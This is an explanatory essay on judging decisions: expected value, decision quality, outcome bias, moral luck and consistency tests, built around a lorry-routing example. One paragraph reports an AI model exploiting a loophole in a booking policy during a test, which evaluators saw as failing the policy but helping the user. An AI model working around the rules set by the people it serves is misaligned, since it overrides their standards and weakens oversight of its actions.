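# Judging decisions without a human evaluator: what makes a decision good, and what profit and other measures leave out

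## What is being judged when a decision is called good or bad?

A decision is a choice among several options, made by a person or a machine that cannot yet know how each would turn out. Several disciplines try to explain what makes such a choice good. Decision theory, which draws on philosophy and mathematics, studies how a rational chooser would act under uncertainty. Statisticians compare rules for acting on data, and economists put prices on the results. A smaller field, called evaluation, studies the logic of judging anything, whether a school programme, a job applicant or a measuring instrument. Software now makes many routine choices, and other software often scores them, which raises the question of which parts of the judging still need a person. The answer depends on what is being judged and what the person would do.

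### The parts of a decision problem

We will use one example throughout. A haulage firm uses a program to choose routes for its lorries. For one delivery, the program can choose the usual road or a short cut. The short cut saves the firm $100 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the lorry gets stuck in a jam and the firm loses $500. The short cut passes 300 households, and each trip along it exposes each household to noise and danger valued at 20 cents, whether or not there is a jam.

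| Short cut, compared with the usual road | Clear (probability 0.9) | Jam (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | +$100 | −$500 |
| The 300 households together | −$60 | −$60 |

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) formally lists what a decision problem must contain before anyone can grade an answer to it. The list is meant for researchers who run experiments on how people choose with the help of charts or AI predictions, but it also fits the lorry example. The state is a fact about the world that the chooser does not know at the time, in this case whether the short cut is clear. The possible states are finite in number and mutually exclusive. The chooser picks from a set of actions, which decision theorists also call options, and here these are the two roads. Before acting, the chooser may receive a signal, which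 is any information that correlates with the state, such as a traffic report. A joint probability distribution links signals to states. Finally, a scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to every pair of action and state. The firm's row in the table, with zero for the usual road, is a scoring rule.

Given these parts, the best action can be calculated. The chooser starts from prior probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule on seeing the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 after the program has read its traffic data, the short cut has an expected value to the firm of 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = $40 a trip.

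In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a traveller scores 0.5 for booking a flight that leaves on time and −1 for booking one that runs late. Declining scores −0.5 if the flight would have been on time and 0.8 if it would have been late. Suppose (the frequencies are invented) that a delay warning appears on 30 flights in every 100, and that 12 of those 30 run late. By Bayes' rule, a traveller who sees the warning should put the chance of delay at 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4. Booking then has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, and declining has one of 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.02, so the traveller should decline. Hullman and colleagues also describe a simpler scoring rule, under which booking a late flight and declining an on-time one each cost 50 cents. Under that rule, a traveller who sees the same warning expects to lose 20 cents by booking and 30 cents by declining, and so should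 book.

The flight, the warning and the traveller's beliefs are the same in both cases. Only the standard differs, meaning the rule for which outcomes or choices count as better. A metric, by contrast, is a measured number used to apply a standard, such as minutes of delay or dollars in an account.

A standard for choices under uncertainty has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella to carry 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it at home 4. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. Someone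 has to set these values, and the theory does not settle whose values they are. According to the encyclopedia, they may represent one person's preferences, which need not be selfish, or what is objectively better. A haulier could count only its own money, or its neighbours' sleep as well, and calculate expected value the same way.

The list of states covers only what *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls "known unknowns". Decision theory doesn't address possibilities that nobody thought to list. For example, the table above doesn't include the short cut collapsing into an old mine, so no calculation from it could have allowed for that.

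### Outcome, choice, process, policy

Suppose the program sends a lorry down the short cut on Tuesday, and a manager calls that a bad decision. She could mean at least four things.

She might be talking about the outcome, meaning what happened afterwards to everyone the decision affected. Perhaps the lorry sat in a jam and the firm lost its $500. An outcome is a fact about the world, and it can differ from the decider's account of it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic to testing agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps with software tools), gives the example of a booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly than this report does, to cover only the final state of the test environment. In this report, the lorry's outcome includes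 the noise on Tuesday, even if no database records it.

Or she might be judging the choice, given the information the program had. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. The experimenter should judge each choice by whether it maximised the expected score given the forecast that the person saw, so taking an umbrella isn't wrong just because the simulated day turned out dry. This verdict is *ex ante*, based on what the chooser knew at the time, rather than *ex post*, based on what happened afterwards.

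An ex ante verdict is fair only if the chooser could have worked out the best answer, and researchers often overlook this condition. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, answers could be scored against an uncertain fact, and the researchers in all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants, in at least one version of the experiment, enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best response. In most of these studies, then, researchers faulted people who could have found the best response only by luck or by guessing what the researchers had in mind. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also analysed answers under a different scoring rule from the one they had used to reward participants. The sample comes only from computing venues,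 and four of the papers gave too little detail to tell what participants knew.

Her complaint might instead be about how the program arrived at its choice. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon separated this from the quality of the choice itself. Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the given goals under the given constraints. The actor's goals are the only thing about the actor that matters to this test. His example is the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional limits. Once the prices and limits are fixed, there is one right answer, however someone reaches it. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Standard decision theory is mostly about substantive rationality. The reference article *Decision Theory* points out that expected utility is a way to assess what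 a decision procedure produces, not a procedure itself. A rational chooser need only act *as if* she had calculated it.

For some problems, though, an evaluator can reasonably judge little besides the process. One of Simon's examples is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest tour through a set of towns. A shortest tour exists, but the number of possible tours grows so fast that no computer can try them all once there are more than a few dozen towns. It would be pointless to blame a salesman for missing the shortest tour, and more sensible to ask whether he used a good search method. Much the same applies to a program that has to route forty deliveries.

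Examining how a decision was made also shows what to fix. Hullman and colleagues identify four points at which a decision-maker can do worse than a perfectly rational one: in its initial beliefs, in reading the signal, in updating its beliefs, and in choosing an action that fits them. If the lorry program took the short cut because it misread a traffic feed, the firm needs to fix how the program reads the feed. If it read the feed correctly but chose the option with the lower expected value, the fault is elsewhere in the code, even though the lorry ends up in the same jam.

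Finally, the manager may be judging the program's policy rather than Tuesday's decision alone. A policy is a rule that maps situations to choices, and this one sends lorries down the short cut on hundreds of days. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) defines a decision rule as a function from data to actions, possibly with some randomness in the action. The rule's merit in a given state of the world is its payoff averaged over all the data that might have come in. Its regret is the gap between that average and the best average that any feasible rule could reach if its designer knew the true state.

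An old experiment that Simon recounts shows why the policy should be judged separately from the outcome. People watch a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and earn a reward for each correct guess at the next symbol. Always guessing X is right 70% of the time, but hardly anyone does it. Most people look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time and O about 30%, so they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Someone who correctly guesses O earns the reward despite following a poor policy.

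Judging a policy requires many trials and a choice of how to combine the results. Anthropic's guide recommends running an agent on the same task repeatedly because its behaviour varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The 98% figure matters to a programmer who can throw away two bad drafts, but a customer who wants a refund handled properly every time will care about the 42%.

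### Three jobs for a human evaluator

An evaluator is whoever or whatever applies a standard and gives the verdict. The claim that a decision "needs a human evaluator" can mean that a human must supply the standard, do the measuring, or give the verdict. Someone can accept any one of these and deny the other two.

A person can set the standard for a judgment without taking the measurements or giving the verdict. For example, somebody sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. A sensor logs the temperature every minute, and at the end of the month a script counts the minutes within one degree of the setting and prints "pass" if they exceed 95%. The standard includes the one-degree tolerance and the 95% threshold as well as the setting, and a person chose all three.

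The same division appears in evaluation theory. In *The Nature of Evaluation Part I*, Scriven (1999) argues that an evaluative conclusion usually needs both factual premises, about how a thing performs and what effects it has, and value premises, from sources such as law, professional codes, studies of what people need, or ethics. These premises must then be combined, and a complicated case may have several hundred of them. Julian King, who writes about evaluation practice, says the judgement rests on criteria (what matters), standards (how good is good enough) and evidence.

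Scriven (2001), in *Evaluation*, observes that the high jump may require no judgement, only measurement against an established standard. Officials need only see whether the bar stays up. In diving, merit is visible mainly to a trained eye, so the judges do the measuring, and the medal is decided by arithmetic on their marks. Appeal court judges take the law largely from elsewhere and the facts from the trial record, and they add the ruling.

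The firm's accounts can include the lorry's $100 and $500 without anyone's help. The 20 cents is harder to measure. A microphone at the kerb measures decibels, but someone or something still has to convert those into what the noise is worth to the people who live there.

People who test AI agents already assign these jobs to different graders. Anthropic describes using code, AI models and humans as graders. A single test may use all three, and passing may depend on a combined score or on every grader agreeing. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid answers that its programmers did not foresee. Human graders are slow and expensive, and one of their main uses is to check that the AI graders are marking sensibly.

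On a test task about booking a flight, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic thought it had found a better solution for the user. The measurement was accurate and the verdict followed from the test's standard, so the people who disagreed with the verdict were objecting to the standard. An airline that had written the policy to prevent such bookings might well agree with the verdict, and examining the agent's actions more closely would not show who was right.

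## Can a decision be good and still turn out badly?

Suppose the lorry does get stuck on Tuesday, and the firm loses its $500. A decision analyst would not call the choice bad because of that. Decision analysis is a branch of engineering and management that helps organisations choose under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, who named the field in 1964, held that nobody can rate a decision by the quality of its outcome, as Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’* reports. This position rests on his view of probability. According to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a memoir by four of his colleagues, Howard thought that a probability describes what somebody knows, rather than a frequency in the world. The 0.1 chance of a jam therefore reflects the information the program had on Tuesday morning, and what happened to the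 lorry at noon cannot change it.

If the chance of a jam is *p*, the firm's expected saving from the short cut is (1 − *p*) × $100 − *p* × $500, or $100 − $600*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 1/6. At *p* = 0.1 the expected saving is $40, so a firm that takes the short cut whenever *p* = 0.1 will lose $500 on about one trip in ten but still save money on average. If the chance of a jam estimated from the traffic data had been 0.2, the expected saving would have been −$20, and taking the short cut would have been a bad choice even on the four days in five when the lorry got through.

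The decision most likely to win is the best one only if the stakes are equal. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (National Academies, 2026), part of an American guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, oversimplifies when it recommends the outlook of poker players, for whom the correct decision is the one most likely to win. If a jam cost the firm $1,000, the short cut would still "win" nine times out of ten, but it would lose $10 a trip on average.

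*What's a Good Decision?*, a handout for managers from ELITE Leadership Institute, points out another problem with judging by results. The manager sees only what happened on the road the lorry took, and the usual road might have been blocked that day as well.

### Six elements, one of them from outside

Decision analysts require more than choosing the option with the highest expected value, because someone could calculate expected values correctly but for the wrong problem. In *The Requirements for Decision Quality*, a chapter of their 2016 book, Carl Spetzler, Hannah Winter and Jennifer Meyer list six things a good decision needs: an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and tradeoffs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action.

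The frame is the problem the decision is meant to solve. The lorry program treats the delivery as fixed and chooses only the road, but perhaps the firm should consider delivering at night. Alternatives are the options under consideration, and the program can't pick a third road if it has been given only two. Information includes the traffic feed and a realistic estimate of how uncertain it is. Values and tradeoffs cover what the firm wants and how much of one thing it would give up for another, such as money for punctuality. Reasoning combines all of this into a choice, as in the sum above.

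Commitment was added later. OR/MS Today credits this partly to Myron Tribus, an engineer who was a client of Howard's group and became a convert to "total quality management". Analysts had found that an organisation can know what it should do and still not do it, because the people who must act disagree or had no part in the choice. A program that dispatches lorries automatically meets this requirement easily, as long as the drivers follow its instructions.

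Strategic Decisions Group, the consulting firm that Howard and Spetzler founded with two colleagues in 1981, compares the six elements to a chain in *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) and says a decision is no better than its weakest link. The firm's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) asks deciders to give their own rating of each element, from 0% to 100%, before choosing. A rating of 100% means that further improvement would cost more than it gains, so the haulage firm needn't survey every lane in the county to save $40. If the program scores 95% on five elements but 20% on alternatives, the whole decision scores 20%.

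Values differ from the other elements because the method takes them as given. The ELITE Leadership Institute defines a good decision as one that is logically consistent with the decider's alternatives, information and values. In CBS News' *How do you define a "good" decision?*, Spetzler gives the example of a company that might want to maximise shareholder value or just to survive. A haulier that a single $500 loss would bankrupt could reasonably refuse the short cut, even if a richer one could reasonably take it.

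The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality*, a checklist for people without expert training, includes the question "How does it affect others I care about?" For a haulier who cares about the 300 households, their $60 outweighs the $40, so the usual road is the better choice. For one who doesn't, the program can score 100% on all six elements and still send the lorry past their homes. Howard started the first ethics course in Stanford's engineering school and told students to stay out of activities they found objectionable. But that advice came from his ethics, and the six elements would work just as well for someone who ignored it.

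Even people making their own decisions may not list everything they value. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which people facing important decisions left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant to them. A program that works from one manager's list of aims may therefore miss things the manager wants.

### Outcome bias

Decision analysts regard the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary, but other people find it hard to apply. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which students read about risky decisions, learned the odds and the result, and, in most of the experiments, rated the thinking behind each decision. The students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so the result gave them no further evidence about the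 quality of the thinking, and any effect it had on their ratings was a bias.

In the first experiment, 20 students judged 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). One case was a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The physician's decision to operate received a mean rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. But students gave the two versions the same rating in 46% of comparisons, often because they remembered their earlier answer.

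A physician might know more than a medical case describes, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, their mean rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, the result of the gamble he had turned down still affected their ratings, which averaged 15.1 if they learned that he would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that he would have won.

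The last experiment set the outcome against the quality of the reasoning. Its 111 subjects, who were taking Baron's own course on thinking and decision making, imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards. The subject and the student would each get $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a mystery. In one version the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer reds, but it makes less sense after a red card. A student who lost the first draw and then switched had therefore reasoned better than one who won and then switched. Yet of the 29 subjects who heard that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who heard that the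 student had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The table gives the mean ratings from both studies.

| Who chose the operation | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
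|---|---|---|
| Physician, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gaps were larger in 2023, though the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare. The replication used a single scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1988 paper. A preprint, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, reports an attempt to confirm a related finding, that luck changes how ethical a decision seems to observers, but its main analysis did not find the effect.

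The two studies differ on whether people think they should ignore outcomes. Baron and Hershey asked eight people at the end of their first experiment, and seven said that outcomes should not count, but those seven still showed the bias. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 out of 5 in every group, and only 44 people answered below the midpoint. Those 44 also rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96), which looks like a mistake by their own standard. Most of the others seem to reject the decision analysts' principle, unless they took "the outcome" to mean the possible results that the patient had to weigh. Calling their ratings biased assumes that the principle is right.

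For anyone who does accept it, these experiments are a reason not to let someone who knows the result judge the decision. If the program logged its probabilities before departure, a script can use them to compare the expected values of the two roads, and a jam that happened later won't affect the comparison. A human reviewer could get the same protection by working from the same log with the result removed.

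### When the outcome is all there is to go on

Baron and Hershey think a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when an evaluator can't see what the decision-maker knew. They consider this evidence especially important when decision-makers have a reason to hide what they knew. This is why governments usually set up inquiries after space-shuttle accidents rather than after successful launches.

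Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence from a bad outcome is. Suppose the haulage firm buys its routing program from a supplier that won't reveal how it works. A sound copy takes the short cut only when the chance of a jam is 10%, while a faulty copy ignores the traffic feed and meets a jam on 30% of trips. If the firm initially thinks the two are equally likely, one jam raises the probability that its copy is faulty from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 75%. If only 5% of copies are faulty, the same jam raises the probability from 5% to about 14%. If the firm can inspect the program and see that it is sound, the jam doesn't change its estimate.

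In 1992 Hershey and Baron used this point to criticize research on the subject, including work by the psychologist Raanan Lipshitz. They argued that evidence of people judging by outcomes does not prove bias, since judging by outcomes is sometimes justified. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". An ordinary example of this fallacy is reasoning that because rain makes the street wet, a wet street means it must have rained. The version for decisions would be that because bad decisions usually end badly, one that ended badly was probably bad. The firm with 1 faulty copy in 20 would be wrong to conclude that its program is probably faulty, since the program is still 86% likely to be sound. It would also be wrong to ignore the jam, which has nearly tripled the chance of a fault. A single trip is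 weak evidence compared with a long record of trips.

### Blame and luck

Some philosophers think that outcomes matter to our judgements of people even when we know everything about the decision. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published an essay called "Moral Luck" in 1976. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Nagel considered a driver who is slightly at fault because he has not had his brakes checked. He is guilty only of minor carelessness if no child steps into the road, but if one does and is killed, he and others will blame him for the death, though he had no control over where the child was.

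Nagel saw a conflict between our principle that people are responsible only for what they control and the way we actually judge them, and he doubted that it has a solution. Someone who holds firmly to the principle will say that the two careless drivers are equally to blame and that one was unlucky.

A decision analyst can accept much of this, because judging a person is different from judging a choice. For that reason, Baron and Hershey asked about "quality of thinking" and avoided the word "responsibility". They add that punishing people more when the consequences are worse can be a sensible rule, since courts seldom know exactly what someone knew, and a simple rule sets a clearer precedent. So the haulage firm might owe compensation for an accident on the short cut even if sending the lorry there was reasonable.

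### Knowingly choosing second best

A person can make a good decision while knowing that it won't have the best outcome. In a 1991 paper in *Ethics*, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a physician, Jill, whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't find out which is which. Clearly she should prescribe A, even though she knows that whichever of B and C is the cure would do better.

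Expected value explains the answer. Using invented numbers, a full cure has a value of 100, partial relief 80, and death −10,000. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −4,950. If A is certain to bring partial relief, its expected value is 80.

Philosophers disagree about what "ought" means here. On the objective view, Jill ought to do whatever would in fact be best, so if B is the cure she ought to prescribe B, though nobody should blame her for prescribing A. On the subjective view, what she ought to do depends on her beliefs or evidence, so she ought to prescribe A. Jackson argued that a moral theory has to guide action, and that a fact Jill has no access to can't guide her.

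Objectivists reply by appealing to advice. If a colleague who has seen the laboratory results says "you ought to give him B", the colleague seems to be correcting Jill on the question she was trying to answer. In response, Jackson accepted that there are many "oughts", each relative to somebody's information, and reserved the plain word "ought" for the one that bears most directly on the agent's choice.

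This case is a problem for the objective view because Jill knows in advance that prescribing A is objectively wrong. If she cared only about avoiding objective wrongs, A is the one drug she would rule out. Peter Graham, who defended the objective view in 2010, replied that some wrongs are much worse than others, and that a conscientious person may accept a small one to avoid risking a grave one. This gives the right answer, but Jill reaches it by weighing wrongs by their seriousness and likelihood, which is close to how she would weigh outcomes under the subjective view. The subjective view looks more useful for judging a choice, as opposed to describing what would have been best.

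Judging a decision by the information available at the time still requires choosing which information counts. Suppose the lorry program misreads a feed that clearly reports a traffic jam. Its choice was sensible given its misreading but poor given what the feed reported. Under the six elements, the choice should be judged against the feed, because they require reliable information up to the point where gathering more is no longer worthwhile. An evaluator who follows them has to check the feed as well as the program's log.

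### Reasons, and a chance to object

Perhaps no single test suits every decision. Keren and de Bruin (2003), in *On the Assessment of Decision Quality*, observe that it is often not obvious what makes a decision good, and that different classes of decision may need different criteria. They also mention that choosing how to judge a decision is itself a decision, which someone could judge in turn, and so on without end. In practice somebody stops this regress by choosing a criterion, as the haulage firm does when it tells its program to maximise savings.

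One rival criterion is how the decision-maker treats the people affected. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness and machine learning, discusses decisions such as hiring, lending and awarding state benefits. It draws on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. The decision-maker may apply its rules inconsistently, or apply them consistently but have no good reason for them. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes is arbitrary even if he does it the same way every year.

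The shoe rule won't help the coach win, so it fails by his own standard, and it would also fail by the standard of decision analysis. But the chapter also argues that when the stakes are high enough, decision-makers owe some justification to the people they decide about, out of respect for those people's interests. A rejected loan applicant could accept that the bank's model predicts defaults well and still object that nobody will explain the refusal. Her complaint would be valid even if the refusal had maximised the bank's expected profit.

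Letting people contest a decision also helps catch mistakes. In one system for assessing whether sick people qualified for a state-funded carer, a form asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. A caseworker who heard an objection would have seen the absurdity at once, but the software had no field for it. Similarly, a loan applicant can point out an error in her credit file to a loan officer, but an automated process may give her no way to do so. These are failures of information, so they already count against a decision under the six elements. Better forms, or software that can accept unexpected objections, might fix many of them without a person.

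The demand for respect is harder to meet that way. The chapter suggests that people can dispute a decision more effectively when identifiable people are in charge of it, and that taking humans out may leave those affected feeling that the institution doesn't think them worth listening to. This is partly a claim about how people feel, and feelings might change as automated decisions become ordinary. It is also unclear how far the duty to listen extends. A firm that picks a road for one delivery surely doesn't owe 300 households a hearing, but they have a better claim to one if its program sends lorries past them every night for a year. If a resident reported that the program had miscounted the houses, the firm could correct its data, but that wouldn't answer a resident who objected that nobody had asked the households before the lorries came.

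## Can consistency alone show that a decision is good?

The tests so far all use something besides the choices, such as the information the program had, the firm's values, or a hearing for the people affected. Suppose an auditor has none of these, only a log of the roads the program chose and the roads it turned down. She can still check whether the choices conflict with one another. If they do, she seems to have found a fault without knowing what the firm wants or what happened to any lorry. This is the most promising way to judge decisions without an outside standard, because a script could do all of it.

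### The utility theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what consistency requires under uncertainty. They published their proof in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The short cut is a lottery with a 90% chance of saving $100 and a 10% chance of losing $500. In the form that textbooks now use, there are four axioms:

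- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

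According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences obey all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

The continuity axiom suggests how to find the utilities. We assign 0 to the worst outcome, losing $500, and 1 to the best, saving $100. We then vary the chance of a clear run until the program is indifferent between the short cut and the usual road. If that happens at 95%, the usual road has a utility of 0.95. A program that maximized average savings would be indifferent at 5/6, or about 83%, so this one is more cautious, and it stays on the usual road when the chance of a clear run is 90%. The end points don't have to be 0 and 1. Multiplying every utility by 600 and subtracting 500 gives −500, 70 and 100, which lead to the same choices. As with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, the scale and zero point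 are arbitrary, but the program's preferences determine the utilities once those are chosen.

A utility in this sense summarises the program's preferences but doesn't justify them, so the theorem doesn't show whether the cautious program or the bolder one is right.

Many people seem to break the independence axiom. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, they prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each side, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. But as Helzner (2026) notes in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*,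 the philosopher Isaac Levi explained these choices while keeping independence and dropping the assumption that people can compare every pair of options, so the choices alone don't show which part of the theory has failed.

### Money pumps

Breaking the axioms can cost money. Suppose the haulage firm holds a tunnel permit, and a broker will swap any bridge, tunnel or ferry permit for another of the three for $1. The program prefers the bridge to the tunnel, the tunnel to the ferry, and the ferry to the bridge, and it will pay $1 for each swap to a permit it prefers.

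| Swap | Permit given up | Permit received | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tunnel | Bridge | $1 |
| 2 | Bridge | Ferry | $2 |
| 3 | Ferry | Tunnel | $3 |

The firm now has the permit it began with and $3 less, and the program would repeat the same trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. The auditor can fault the trades without knowing which permit suits the business, because she need only assume that the firm would rather have kept its $3.

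Inconsistent beliefs can make a program lose money in a similar way. If the program gives a clear road and a jam a 60% chance each, it will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the road is clear, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if there is a jam. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so a program that buys both at 60 cents loses 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book.

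Whether inconsistent people suffer such losses in practice is less clear. Someone has to offer them the right swaps, and a chooser who sees where the swaps lead can refuse the first one. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig looked for evidence that breaking rules of this kind harms people, and found little. Perhaps people notice after a few swaps that they are losing money. A program that trades thousands of times an hour with nobody watching might keep making such trades, so its owner has more reason to worry.

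### A consistent program that looks for jams

Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, and the routing program ranks jams first, the usual road second, and a clear short cut last. It takes the short cut only when the traffic data make a jam likely. These preferences can satisfy all four axioms. The broker couldn't lead this program round in a circle, but the program would repeatedly lose the firm $500.

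Any set of preferences that obeys the axioms still obeys them when every preference is reversed, so that the chooser prefers whatever it used to reject. The new utility function is the old one multiplied by −1. So for every program that maximises a firm's expected profit, there could be an equally consistent one that minimises it, and a test of consistency can't distinguish them.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond contrasted coherence with correspondence, which is how well a judgement matches the facts. If a forecaster in the Sahara announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day every morning, his forecasts are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%. A month of dry days would show that they don't correspond to the weather, and a script can check this from a rainfall record. But checking forecasts against the facts wouldn't catch the jam-seeking program either, because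 its fault is in its goal, and it may predict jams very well.

### Sen's and Broome's objections

In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is after. He imagined a dinner guest who politely takes nothing from a fruit basket when one apple is left, but takes an apple when there are two. This breaks a common rule of consistency, which says that adding a second apple shouldn't make anyone switch from taking nothing to taking the first apple. The guest's choices make sense, though, because he wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one. An auditor who had only a log of what he took, and didn't know about table manners, would mistake his politeness for inconsistency.

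One reply is that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes, so the guest never contradicts himself. An example from the philosopher John Broome, writing in the early 1990s, shows that the same reply can remove an apparent cycle of preferences. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences seem to form a cycle. But if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, there are four outcomes and no cycle.

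But anybody can use this defence. The permit program could treat "the ferry, when the bridge was the alternative" as a different outcome from "the ferry, when the tunnel was the alternative". If evaluators allow descriptions this fine, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity, so passing the test is uninformative. Broome's solution was to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice, while a haulier has no obvious reason to care which permit it turned down. But these are judgements about what is worth caring about, and somebody or something has to make them before consistency can be checked.

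Researchers who test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make the same kind of judgement. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose whichever option came first. Its choices are perfectly consistent if an option's place in the list counts as part of the option. The researchers call this behaviour a bias because they think place in the list shouldn't matter. Almost everyone would agree, but the model's choices alone don't show that place shouldn't matter.

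Defenders of consistency can accept all this and still argue that decisions can't all be good unless they are consistent. Once we settle which differences between outcomes count, no ranking of the three permits makes all three swaps improvements. At least one swap was therefore a mistake, whatever the firm wants, though a consistency check can't show which. This seems right, and it makes checking consistency an easy way to find faults, but a poor way to rank decision-makers. A program that sometimes contradicts itself about permits but usually picks sensible roads will serve the firm far better than one that consistently seeks traffic jams.

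### Measuring consistency without an answer key

Sometimes an evaluator has little besides consistency to go on. When deciding which insurance claims to investigate, one of Helzner's examples, there is no list of correct choices, and making one would mean asking experts who may disagree. Outcomes aren't a good substitute, because they depend partly on luck. Helzner therefore proposes to evaluate choices by how closely they follow subjective expected utility, which is expected utility calculated with the chooser's own probabilities. He states this as his standard without arguing that it is the only correct one.

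Real choosers follow the theory only approximately, so Helzner measures conformity by degree. Each option *r* has an expected utility *V*(*r*), on a scale from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best. The probability of choosing it is

*P*(*r*) = exp(α*V*(*r*)) / Σ exp(α*V*(*j*)),

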